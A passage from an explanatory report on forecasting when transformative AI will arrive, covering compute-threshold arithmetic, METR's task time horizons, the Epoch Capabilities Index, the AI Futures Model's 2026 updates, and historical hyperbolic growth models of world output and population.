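| 200,000 tokens | 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP |

These lengths roughly span Epoch AI's 80% interval. The factor of 53 has a similar effect and is even less certain. Epoch AI took it from an internal poll, with a range of about 10 to 290, because it had no reliable data on how quickly trained judges can spot a model's writing.

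In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett explains that the result is an upper bound on the difficulty of training, because developers need not train AI to copy people exactly. A model can be better than any human at research and still be easy to tell apart from a human by its style. Epoch AI therefore moved its estimates two sevenths of the way, in orders of magnitude, toward 10²⁵ FLOP, the size of the largest training runs in 2023. In the 20,000-token example, this lowers the threshold to about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

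The bound also depends on the scaling law holding far beyond the models used to measure it. The 20,000-token example needs more than 10¹⁸ training tokens, about 5 million times as many as GPT-3 used, and nobody has that much human writing. Researchers fitted the law to internet text, but Epoch AI is interested in scientific work.

### From a threshold to a date

A threshold stated for a given year's algorithms has to be compared with effective compute measured from the same year:

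effective compute = spending × price-performance × algorithmic efficiency

Here spending is the cost of a training run, and price-performance means total operations per dollar rather than speed per dollar. To get operations per dollar, Epoch AI multiplies a chip's speed by its useful life and divides by its price. Its formula gives a useful life of three years if speeds improve by 30% a year, and 12 years if they stop improving. The growth factors multiply too, so the earlier formula for the wait becomes

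wait = log(threshold ÷ present effective compute) ÷ log(spending growth × price-performance growth × software growth)

Suppose the threshold is a million times the present level of effective compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and reaches the threshold in log(1,000,000) ÷ log(15), or 5.1 years. The fivefold growth in training compute combines 1.49-fold growth in price-performance with about 3.4-fold growth in spending. The next table shows the result of changing one or two of these rates at a time.

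| Scenario | Growth in compute | Growth in software | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend | 5x | 3x | 5.1 |
| Faster software | 5x | 6x | 4.1 |
| Price-performance stops improving | 3.4x | 3x | 6.0 |
| Software stops improving | 5x | None | 8.6 |
| Spending stops growing | 1.49x | 3x | 9.2 |
| Spending stops growing, faster software | 1.49x | 6x | 6.3 |
| Only price-performance improves | 1.49x | None | 35 |

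Published versions of the first row are similar. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) multiplies 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms to get about 11-fold growth a year, which it rounds down to ten. At tenfold growth, the same gap takes six years to close. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) combines 4.5-fold growth in training compute, threefold growth in efficiency and another threefold gain from improvements made after pretraining, such as better prompting and tool use, for a total of more than 30-fold.

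That last step is reasonable with the threefold software rate, which comes from pretraining loss. It would be a mistake with the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues derived from test scores, because the scores of finished models already reflect much of what developers do after pretraining. It is also easy to count spending twice, since the fivefold growth in training compute already includes spending growth. Multiplying by spending growth again would cut the wait in the first row from 5.1 years to 3.5.

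A forecast date will be too late if the training compute and the threshold are measured against algorithms from different years. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, and Cotra's short-horizon threshold is 10³² FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If software improved threefold a year from 2020 to 2025, matching Grok 4's training with 2020 algorithms would have taken 243 times as much compute, or about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A forecaster who omits this adjustment will date the threshold two years too late.

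### Which input moves the date most

Of the growth rates, spending matters most over the next few years. On a logarithmic scale, it supplies about 45% of the growth in effective compute, software about 40% and price-performance about 15%. If spending stops growing, a millionfold gain in effective compute takes about four years longer. Doubling the software rate from 3x to 6x brings the date forward by a year, while using the older estimate of 1.3x growth in price-performance instead of 1.49x delays it by about three months.

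This is a big change from Moravec's forecast, where only price-performance could close the gap. Cotra included all three factors but expected much slower growth. According to Epoch AI's summary, she assumed that after 2025 spending would double every two years, the price of compute would halve every two and a half, and algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three. At those rates, a combined millionfold gain takes about 15 years.

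Her software rate was the least certain of these assumptions. It came mainly from a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She chose a slower rate because researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on a broad ability. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* puts her rate at about 1.3-fold a year and the rate measured since then at about threefold. In the example above, using 1.3 instead of 3 lengthens the wait from 5.1 years to 7.4.

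Spending growth also has the clearest limit. Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run of 2023 cost $61 million, and assumed that nobody would spend more on one run than a fixed share of gross world product, probably between 0.0137% and 1.46%. That share of 2023's $117 trillion output is between $16 billion and $1.7 trillion. If the cost of the largest run grows 3.4-fold a year, it reaches the lower limit in late 2027 and the upper one around the end of 2031.

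After that, the share of growth in effective compute that comes from price-performance rises from 15% to about 27%, or to 100% if software also stalls. The blogger nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's forecast was little more than an assumption that Moore's law would continue. That was a fair criticism of her later dates, by which spending had already reached its limit, but it applies much less to a forecast of the next five years.

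When effective compute grows 15-fold a year, making the threshold ten times higher delays the date by only ten months. The choice of threshold still matters because the thresholds differ by many orders of magnitude. The evolution anchor is a billion times the short-horizon anchor, and closing that gap takes almost eight years at 15-fold annual growth and 23 years at Cotra's slower rate.

### From a range of thresholds to a range of dates

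Nobody knows which threshold is right, so Cotra gave each one a probability. The same probabilities can be applied to the dates when the thresholds would be reached. The table below does this in simplified form, starting from Grok 4 in mid-2025, using threefold software progress since 2020, and treating each anchor as a single number. In one column, training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, while in the other, spending stops growing at the start of 2028.

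| Anchor | Cumulative weight | Compute keeps growing 5x | Spending stops growing in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | Already passed | Already passed |
| Short horizon | 25% | Start of 2028 | Start of 2028 |
| Genome | 35% | Late 2028 | Mid-2029 |
| Medium horizon | 65% | Early 2030 | Late 2031 |
| Long horizon | 80% | Early 2032 | Mid-2035 |
| Evolution | 90% | Mid-2035 | Late 2041 |

The lifetime threshold has passed without producing transformative AI, so its 5% should go to the other rows in proportion to their weights. This lowers the chance of reaching a sufficient level by early 2030 from 65% to 63%. The late dates in the faster column are not believable. Reaching the evolution anchor by 2035 would take a 200,000-fold increase in spending, which would raise the cost of a $100 million training run to about $20 trillion. Software would also have to become about 16 million times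 as efficient as in 2020, although Cotra assumed a limit on such gains for every anchor.

It is better to calculate a date for each threshold and then combine the dates than to average the thresholds and calculate one date. Averaging the thresholds first is a common mistake, because the evolution anchor is so large that it dominates an ordinary average. Even with a weight of 10%, it raises the average to about 10⁴⁰ FLOP, more than 100,000 times the medium-horizon figure in the middle of Cotra's range.

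Full models also treat the growth rates as uncertain. Each run of Epoch AI's simulation randomly draws a threshold, growth rates, a limit on spending and a limit on software progress, then finds the first year in which effective compute exceeds the threshold. The share of runs that reach the threshold by a given year is the probability of human-level AI by then. Epoch AI's median was 2029, with 10% of runs reaching the threshold by 2025 and 90% by 2084. The long tail comes largely from runs that draw a high threshold and then hit one of the limits. An updated forecast would exclude the runs that reached the threshold by 2025, which lowers the probability of human-level AI by 2030 from 57% to 52%.

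Cotra varied the thresholds but used fixed growth rates for each forecast. Her best guess gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, according to Epoch AI. She also made a cautious and an aggressive forecast. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* compares the three forecasts' probabilities for 2036, which are 2% in the cautious one, 18% in the best guess and 45% in the aggressive one.

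Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only the anchor based on a human brain and tasks lasting hours to days barely changes her central date, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. Those outer anchors still determine how much probability goes to very early and very late dates.

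## Extrapolating measured AI capability

Some forecasters extrapolate what AI systems can do instead of relying on compute thresholds, for which estimates vary widely. Measured capability already reflects better chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms, so forecasters don't need to estimate each of these separately. They still need a capability threshold and a test that stays hard enough to tell the best systems apart.

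### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known series of this kind. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For tasks without reliable timings, it uses estimates.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the agent's chance of success from the time people need.
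4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.
5. METR plots the horizons of successive models against their release dates and calculates the doubling time from the trend.

The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check whether the agent has succeeded. The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works on it. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

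According to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, METR measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5 and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These two points determine the whole curve:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length in minutes ÷ 137)^0.81)

The formula gives GPT-5 a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task. It also implies a 99% horizon of about half a minute. METR does not report horizons at that level, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

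A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks at its 50% horizon. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How the doubling time has changed

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that the length of tasks AI agents could complete, measured by how long the tasks take people, had doubled about every seven months for six years. METR predicted that within five years, agents would complete a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. Five years at that pace is 8.6 doublings, which would increase the task length from one hour to about 380 hours, or more than two months of full-time work.

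Later estimates of the doubling time were shorter. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, and the doubling time since 2023 was about 4.3 months on the new set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time was about 3.6 months.

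The table shows how long it would take to get from a one-week horizon (40 hours) to a one-year horizon (2,000 hours), starting in November 2026.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3x | 40 months | Early 2030 |
| 4.3 months | 6.9x | 24 months | Late 2028 |
| 3.6 months | 10x | 20 months | Mid-2028 |

The fastest rate may be temporary. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* argued in early 2026 that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of companies' spending on compute. A small budget item can grow much faster than the total budget only until it becomes a large one. The November figure does not yet show this slowdown.

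### When the tasks run out

A test cannot measure the capability of a model that solves nearly all of its tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how quickly METR's test reached that point. In January 2026, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra forecast 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of roughly 15 to 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, measured at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

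The top of that interval is 12 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings, which is more than a year of progress even at the fastest doubling time in the table. METR had few tasks this long, and it had estimated rather than measured the human time for many of them. It began warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), published in November, reports METR's results from an updated set of tasks. The set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks extend the scale, but they are hard to calibrate because few people will spend a month on a task so that METR can time them.

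A forecaster needs the slope of the trend more than the exact horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Errors as large as the spread between individual people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If every human time is too long by the same factor, the whole line shifts but its slope stays the same. The slope could still be biased if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are, and the horizon would have grown faster than METR measured.

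Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different flaw in time horizons. Using results from 26 AI systems, they estimated how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Progress between 2 and 30 minutes would have looked faster than it was. However, this can't explain the speed of recent progress, because the leading models' horizons have been well above 30 minutes since early 2025.

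### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's series relies on one collection of tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) merges many benchmarks into a single scale, using the method of Ho and colleagues. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A computer finds the values that best reproduce all the published scores at once. The index can compare two models that were never scored on the same test, as long as enough other models have scores on both tests.

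On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, 73% when its capability is 10 points higher, 88% at 20 points higher and 98% at 40. Near the top, a large gain in capability barely changes the score, so the index also needs a supply of harder benchmarks.

Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models. The rate is 6 points a year for models that do not reason before answering. Extrapolating from September 2024 at the slower rate would have given a gain of 12 points in two years, but the best score rose by about 28. A further 30 points would take five years at the slower rate and just over two at the faster one.

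Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether such changes were real by fitting straight lines and faster-growing curves to four measures of capability and comparing how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models. If reasoning models were the only cause, the trend may have shifted once to a steeper line and need not keep getting steeper.

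### The AI Futures Model in August 2026

An ECI score has no obvious meaning outside the index, so a forecast has to connect it to an event in the world. The AI Futures Model does this for an automated coder, and then simulates how AI speeds up further AI research. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated the effective compute that an automated coder requires by extrapolating three things:

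- **Time horizon.** They chose the horizon that an automated coder would have and found when the trend reaches it.
- **Coding uplift.** They extended the growth in how much AI speeds up programmers.
- **Revenue.** They guessed how much the leading AI developer would earn when it first had an automated coder. Its revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points.

At 15 points a year, the revenue relationship implies tenfold annual growth. The three forecasters expected a slowdown and used a current rate of five- to sevenfold. In May, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had suggested one reason: Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI, so its growth might fall back to the industry-wide rate.

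They gave coding uplift the most weight because its threshold is clearest. Programmers with no help from AI have an uplift of 1, so the quantity that grows exponentially is the uplift minus one:

wait = doubling time × log₂((threshold − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are that the multiplier is 2x now, that the amount above 1x doubles every five months, and that 20x is needed. Going from 2x to 20x would then take 5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1), or about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. The full model's median threshold is 32x, which would move the date to September 2028.

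The five-month doubling time started from surveys of Anthropic's staff. Reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the uplift minus one grew 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3. That is 3.6 doublings, or one about every two months. But the later survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend in capability. If the model is dated to when the trend would have reached its capability, the same gain took about a year, and the doubling time is 3.5 months. Kokotajlo lengthened this to five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the forecast would have been November 2027.

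The surveys also had different respondents, which may explain some of the rise. The first figure is the median for a selection of heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean from another survey.

Each forecaster then combined the three methods and adjusted the result for anything the model left out. These were their dates for an automated coder, assuming nobody deliberately slows development.

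| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The early dates are within five months of each other, while the late ones are forty years apart. Most of the disagreement is about how far to trust the model. Kokotajlo largely accepted its output. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. The group's previous model gave December 2028 for a similar milestone. Lifland had moved that date later too, to 2030, and in August he still thought his date looked better than the model's. Halstead lowered the model's probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60% because he found it too confident.

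### The revision of November 2026

Less than three months later, the forecasters concluded that their model had been too slow. The main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

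Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

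Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was therefore speeding up progress 1.7-fold. A rough check gives the same answer, because 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, and adding the normal pace of 1 gives 1.72. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive, had assigned a probability of less than 4% to a speedup at least that large by November.

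A 1.7x speedup of all progress requires a much larger speedup of the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out for a doubling of overall progress:

1. Progress comes from both software and training compute. If software normally supplies half of it and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. If software supplies two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast.
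2. Software research needs both labor and compute for experiments. If they matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labor, so a threefold speedup takes nine times as much labor.
3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the speedup of labor has to keep rising. Cotra's estimate for late 2026 was about 10x, after allowing for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration AI had caused.

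Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12x, which is close. But the second step is sensitive to the assumption that research output grows with labor to the power of 0.5. If the power were 0.7, a threefold speedup would take less than five times as much labor.

Either figure is far above the 2x that Kokotajlo had used for coding in August. With a present uplift of 10x, his three-parameter formula gives a wait of only about five months. All the forecasters now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They define this as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance before 2029. The forecasters also put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%, and called for a pause or a substantial slowdown in frontier development.

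Their forecasts for the superhuman AI researcher came from several methods. One extends "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running.

| What the forecast extends | Date |
|---|---|
| Research taste, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Automation levels of research tasks at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Research speedup gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
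| Self-reported speedup of labor | Mid-2028 |
| Runs of the AI Futures Model that match the 1.7x estimate | February 2027 |

For the last row, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speedup in May made the forecast later, because it ruled out many of the simulations in which the speedup was rising fastest. Most of the five rows depend on data from Anthropic, so they are not independent confirmations.

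The size of the acceleration is less certain than its existence. Including models from all developers lowers METR's estimate from 1.9x to 1.4x. If AI still accounts for 80% of the increase above 1x, its contribution falls from 1.7x to about 1.3x. METR suggests that the estimates differ because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

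*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) found that the data also fit another pattern well, with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models and then growth at 1.63 times the old rate. A forecaster should not extrapolate the jump, because it came from a change in the kind of model. Outsiders cannot determine which pattern is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

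### Units, thresholds and the shape of the curve

*General capability* (Lewis 2026) objects that no scale of AI capability has equal units. One degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on a thermometer, but nobody knows whether going from 150 to 151 on the ECI is as big an improvement as going from 100 to 101. Statements such as "progress has doubled" therefore depend on the scale. METR's estimate means that Anthropic's models gained index points about twice as fast, but not necessarily that their real capability improved twice as fast.

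The objection is weaker against a forecast date, because forecasting a date requires a steady trend and a threshold but not equal units. For time horizons, nobody agrees on the threshold. Coding uplift partly solves this problem because its units have a direct meaning. A programmer with an uplift of 20x finishes a year's coding in under three weeks. Choosing a threshold for uplift still takes judgment, and the measure covers only coding.

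A simple example shows why assuming faster-than-exponential growth changes time-horizon forecasts so much. Suppose the horizon first doubles in four months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Even infinitely many doublings then take only 40 months:

| Increase needed in the horizon | Steady doubling every 4 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 50-fold | 23 months | 18 months |
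| 1,000-fold | 40 months | 26 months |
| 1,000,000-fold | 80 months | 35 months |

Under this assumption, the threshold hardly matters, and the forecast depends mostly on the 10% figure. METR found that an exponential fitted the horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola did. The doubling time has shortened since then, which is consistent with a hyperbola, but a one-time speed-up would look much the same over so few years.

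The original model behind AI 2027, the group's 2025 scenario, included a curve of this kind. In August 2025 a commenter on tdo's post pointed out that the curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of the year, but GPT-5 had then reached only 25 minutes. The horizon would have had to double about every six weeks to reach four hours in time. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model with one that put full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because the new model assumes that AI will speed up research less before that point. METR's finding concerns this speedup, which Lifland and colleagues now place five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, so if METR is right, the December correction went too far.

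### Test tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Most jobs depend on knowledge of earlier decisions and on other people, and success is harder to define. METR acknowledges that agents do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running automatic tests. It compares an AI with an eight-hour horizon to a new hire or a freelancer rather than to an employee who knows the project. In its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports.

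Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data OpenAI and Google had published on their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, horizons projected from ECI scores were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Part of the gap may come from converting index points into hours, since the projections are not METR's own measurements.

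A constant gap would delay a forecast without stopping the trend. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or 18 months at the latest pace and almost three years at the original one. METR's results in other domains support this view, since they also show exponential growth at similar rates but from different starting levels. Naam's more serious point is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections did. Four months of data from one company cannot establish a trend, but if the pattern lasts, the error in forecasts based on clean tasks will grow each year, and they will predict dates that are too early.

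### How far to trust reported speedups

Coding uplift concerns real work, but most of the figures are people's own estimates of their speedup. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools sped them up (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*). Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04x for coding uplift comes from a later trial, which METR (2026) considers unreliable and probably biased downward. Many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the trial lost the people who were likely to benefit most. METR also had trouble measuring the time spent by programmers who ran several agents at once.

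METR (2026) criticized the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for its sample size and question framing, among other problems. The AI Futures Project accepts that Anthropic's employees probably overestimate their uplift, but replies that a constant bias would not change the doubling time. If staff always report three times the true gain, a reported rise in uplift from 1.25x to 4x is really a rise from 1.08x to 2x. The gain still grows 12-fold, although the present uplift is half the reported figure.

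The growth rate also differs between surveys. METR (2026) asked people how much AI tools had changed the value of their work. Looking back, they estimated 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and they expected 2.5x for March 2027. The first two answers imply that the gain doubled in about seven months. Using that doubling time in Kokotajlo's August calculation gives early 2029 instead of May 2028. The slower growth expected after March 2026 implies a doubling time of about 20 months, which gives late 2033. The value of someone's work usually rises less than their coding speed, so these dates are probably too late for an automated coder.

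Records of completed work avoid the problem of self-assessment. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) used several economic models to infer that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no more verbose. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

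## Fitting growth curves to centuries of world output

Measurements of AI capability cover only a few years, but estimates of world population and output go back thousands of years and show growth speeding up. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, points out that the world economy doubled between 2000 and 2019, while its earliest doublings probably took millennia. If growth has sped up before, it could speed up again, and Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause.

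Some people have tried to use these curves to forecast AI. They argue that only transformative AI could make the world economy grow by 30% a year, so if a curve fitted to history reaches that rate in the 2040s, they would expect transformative AI by then.

### The doomsday formula

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a formula for world population in the journal *Science*. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, because its members compete for food. The three researchers argued that people are different because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might cope better with its environment and grow faster. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958:

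population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

For the year 2000, the time left until 2026.87 is 26.87 years. Raised to the power 0.99, this is 26.0, which gives a population of 6.9 billion. At 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, the formula divides by zero and its population becomes infinite. That date falls on a Friday and is von Foerster's birthday, which Roodman takes as a sign that the authors were partly joking.

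| Year | Formula | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion |

According to the formula, each doubling takes about half the time left until doomsday: 100 years from 1827, 50 from 1927 and 25 from 1977. For more than three decades, the real population stayed ahead of the formula. Umpleby subtitled a 1987 article "Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, notes that this was still true in 1994, halfway to doomsday. But population growth had already peaked in 1968, at 2.1% a year, and then fell by half. By 2020 the formula required growth of 14% a year. The date passed in November 2026 with about 8 billion people alive.

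The formula had fitted the 24 estimates to within about 7%, and the published margin of error on the date was only five and a half years. That margin allowed for scatter in the data but not for the possibility that people would start having fewer children. It also understated the uncertainty due to scatter. *End of the world in 2026?* shows that a doomsday around 2100, with an exponent of 1.17, also fits the population record reasonably well.

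Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict the date of doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These errors are measured against a later forecast rather than an actual event, so they show only that the predicted date stabilized as data accumulated.

### Why a larger economy might grow faster

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gave this pattern an economic explanation. Collins (2013), in *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential*, summarizes its two assumptions: more people produce more ideas, and in a poor society better technology leads to more people rather than higher incomes. Together they produce a feedback loop:

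1. Technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people who might invent something.
2. Better technology raises income above subsistence, so more children survive.
3. Population grows until income falls back to subsistence. If technology that is 1% better can feed 3% more people, population grows three times as fast as technology.
4. The larger population improves technology faster still.

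Population's growth rate is then proportional to its size. A more general version is

growth rate = s × size^B

where s is a constant. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is anything above 0, growth is hyperbolic and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Kremer's theory implies that B is 1, and the doomsday formula has a B of 1.01.

Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with each other and found that those with larger starting populations had faster technological change and population growth. This comparison is useful because the world as a whole has only one history, but few societies were isolated long enough to compare.

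The same feedback can work through investment. Roodman describes an economy that starts with one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output per year. Output is proportional to technology, and doubling the other three inputs together also doubles output. Over each generation, investment increases every input by the economy's annual output at the start of that generation. The table extends his example by one generation and compares it with an economy whose technology never improves.

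| Generation | Amount of each input | Output per year | Output per year if technology is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 36 | 4 |
| 3 | 42 | 1,764 | 8 |

With fixed technology, output doubles every generation, which is ordinary exponential growth. When technology improves too, output grows 4-fold, then 9-fold, then 49-fold. Standard growth models avoid this acceleration by assuming that technology and labor grow at a steady rate regardless of output. Roodman argues that these models therefore don't explain steady growth.

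### Hanson's growth modes

Growth can also speed up in jumps. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, models history as a few long periods of exponential growth, each more than a hundred times faster than the last. A new way of producing things starts as a tiny part of the economy and has little effect on the total until it outgrows the old one. These are the modes in Hanson's preferred version:

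| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson's model missed the data by 1.7% on average, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But Hanson's model has eight adjustable parameters, so it should fit better than a simple hyperbola even if neither is right.

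To predict the next mode, Hanson assumed that it would speed up growth by about as much as earlier modes had. Dividing the current mode's doubling time of 6.3 years by the earlier speedup factors gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. An alternative version with four modes gives doubling times from less than three weeks to four years, and possible starting dates that include 2032, 2066 and 2162. All of these figures come from three or four past transitions, including one from animal brain growth to human population growth. In a later version, Hanson concluded that history "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century, with a doubling time of days.

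So far, the model has predicted growth in the industrial mode badly. That mode has a doubling time of 6.3 years, or growth of almost 12% a year, and Hanson thought the world was in the middle of a slow transition to that rate. He estimated that world output was then doubling about every 15 years, but after 2000 it took 19 years to double.

### Roodman's random-growth model

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, returned to a single accelerating curve but added chance. A plague or an early invention affects all later growth, so Roodman let random shocks hit the economy at every moment:

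dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

Y is gross world product and dY is its change over a very short time, dt. The term with s is growth from reinvested output, and B has the same meaning as before. The term with δ covers steady losses, such as forgotten knowledge. The last term adds random shocks, where dW is a random step and σ sets the size of the shocks.

Roodman fitted the equation to estimates of output from 10,000 BC to 2019, by a method called maximum likelihood:

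1. Start from one figure in the series and use the equation to calculate how likely each possible value of the next figure is. Substituting X = Y^(−B) turns the equation into one from finance that has a known solution.
2. Find how likely the actual next figure was, and repeat for the whole series.
3. Give uncertain figures less weight. The oldest count about a third as much as the newest.
4. Search for the values of s, B, δ and σ that make the whole series most likely.

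This method can handle very uneven gaps between observations. Roodman's first two figures are 5,000 years apart and the last two are nine years apart.

The estimate of B was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so the growth rate doubles each time output rises about 3.5-fold. Starting from 2019 output, the median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The model put the chance of output never becoming infinite at about 1 in 10⁶⁹, although Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make infinity only a possibility.

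Other reasonable choices of data move the date, especially the choice between output and population:

| Data | Median date of infinity |
|---|---|
| Output since 10,000 BC, every ten years after 1950 | 2047 |
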